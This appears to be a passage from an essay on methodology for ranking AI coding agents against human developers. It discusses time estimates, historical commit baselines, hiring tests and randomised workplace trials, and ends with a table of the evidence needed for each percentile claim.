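Experts can estimate how long a task would take without anyone attempting it. Estimating a percentile is harder because they would have to judge what share of back-end developers would do worse than the agent.

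Even time estimates can be weak. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its author wrote for METR that nobody completed in a timed attempt. METR's estimate of the task's length therefore relied mainly on the hours that the author's own tester reported, and pay rose with those hours. An evaluator who needs estimates should pay a flat fee for them and check some against timed attempts.

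AI estimates cost even less. On the cybersecurity challenges, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Estimates may also describe a different kind of person from the one who was timed. *WeirdML time horizons* used estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI, while METR timed experienced contractors. The WeirdML doubling time of about five months is close to METR's long-run figure of seven, but that doesn't show that either set of times is right.

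#### Using old human work

A study could avoid the shortage of unaided developers by using human work from before agents became common. The collection in *Agent or Human?* includes 2.5 million human commits from the 15 months before June 2021, when the first preview of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, came out.

Finding old work that matches the new is harder. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared how people and agents revise code within one organisation. The 23 repositories with agents' work had almost no earlier history, so the human data came from 122 older repositories, and the paper calls the comparison descriptive rather than controlled. The human data ended in September 2022, three years before the first commit that credited an AI tool. Copilot had been available in some form for over a year by then, so a few of those developers may have used it without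 saying so.

Old commits also show only the work developers chose to keep. They seldom show how long the work took or how many other people could have done it, and public code may be in the agent's training data. Unpublished hiring tests are better because many people attempted the same tasks under a time limit and the employer kept the failed attempts. These tests would give the agent's percentile among past applicants, which the employer could check by giving the same test to a small random sample of current developers.

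### Ranking an agent on the job

The full study would still cover only tasks that fit into four hours. To rank an agent at the whole job, employers would have to randomly assign each vacancy to either the agent or a newly hired developer, then compare them after six months or more. The comparison would cover maintenance, dealings with clients, faults that appeared later, and the time colleagues spent supervising. Colleagues would know which workers were agents, so the study would need outside reviewers and objective records. It would rank the agent among new hires, who are again a selected group.

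The table sets out the evidence that each kind of claim needs, using the 95th percentile as the example for all but the contest.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent outperforms the best contestants | First place on new problems under the contest's own rules, repeated in several contests | Regular defeats in later contests, or evidence that it had seen the problems |
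| It outscores 95% of applicants for a job | Every applicant's score on the same unpublished test, with the same time limit and known tools, and the agent's average over several runs without hints | More than 5% of applicants matching or beating that average |
| It outscores 95% of back-end developers on self-contained tasks | A confidence interval wholly above 92, from at least 456 randomly drawn developers and well over 100 randomly drawn tasks, with blind grading | An interval wholly below 95, or at least four of 20 randomly drawn developers matching or beating it on a broad set of tasks |
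| It is better at the job than 95% of back-end developers | A high rank in randomised trials lasting months, across many employers, with supervision counted as a cost | A clearly lower rank in such trials, or supervision that takes up most of the time saved |
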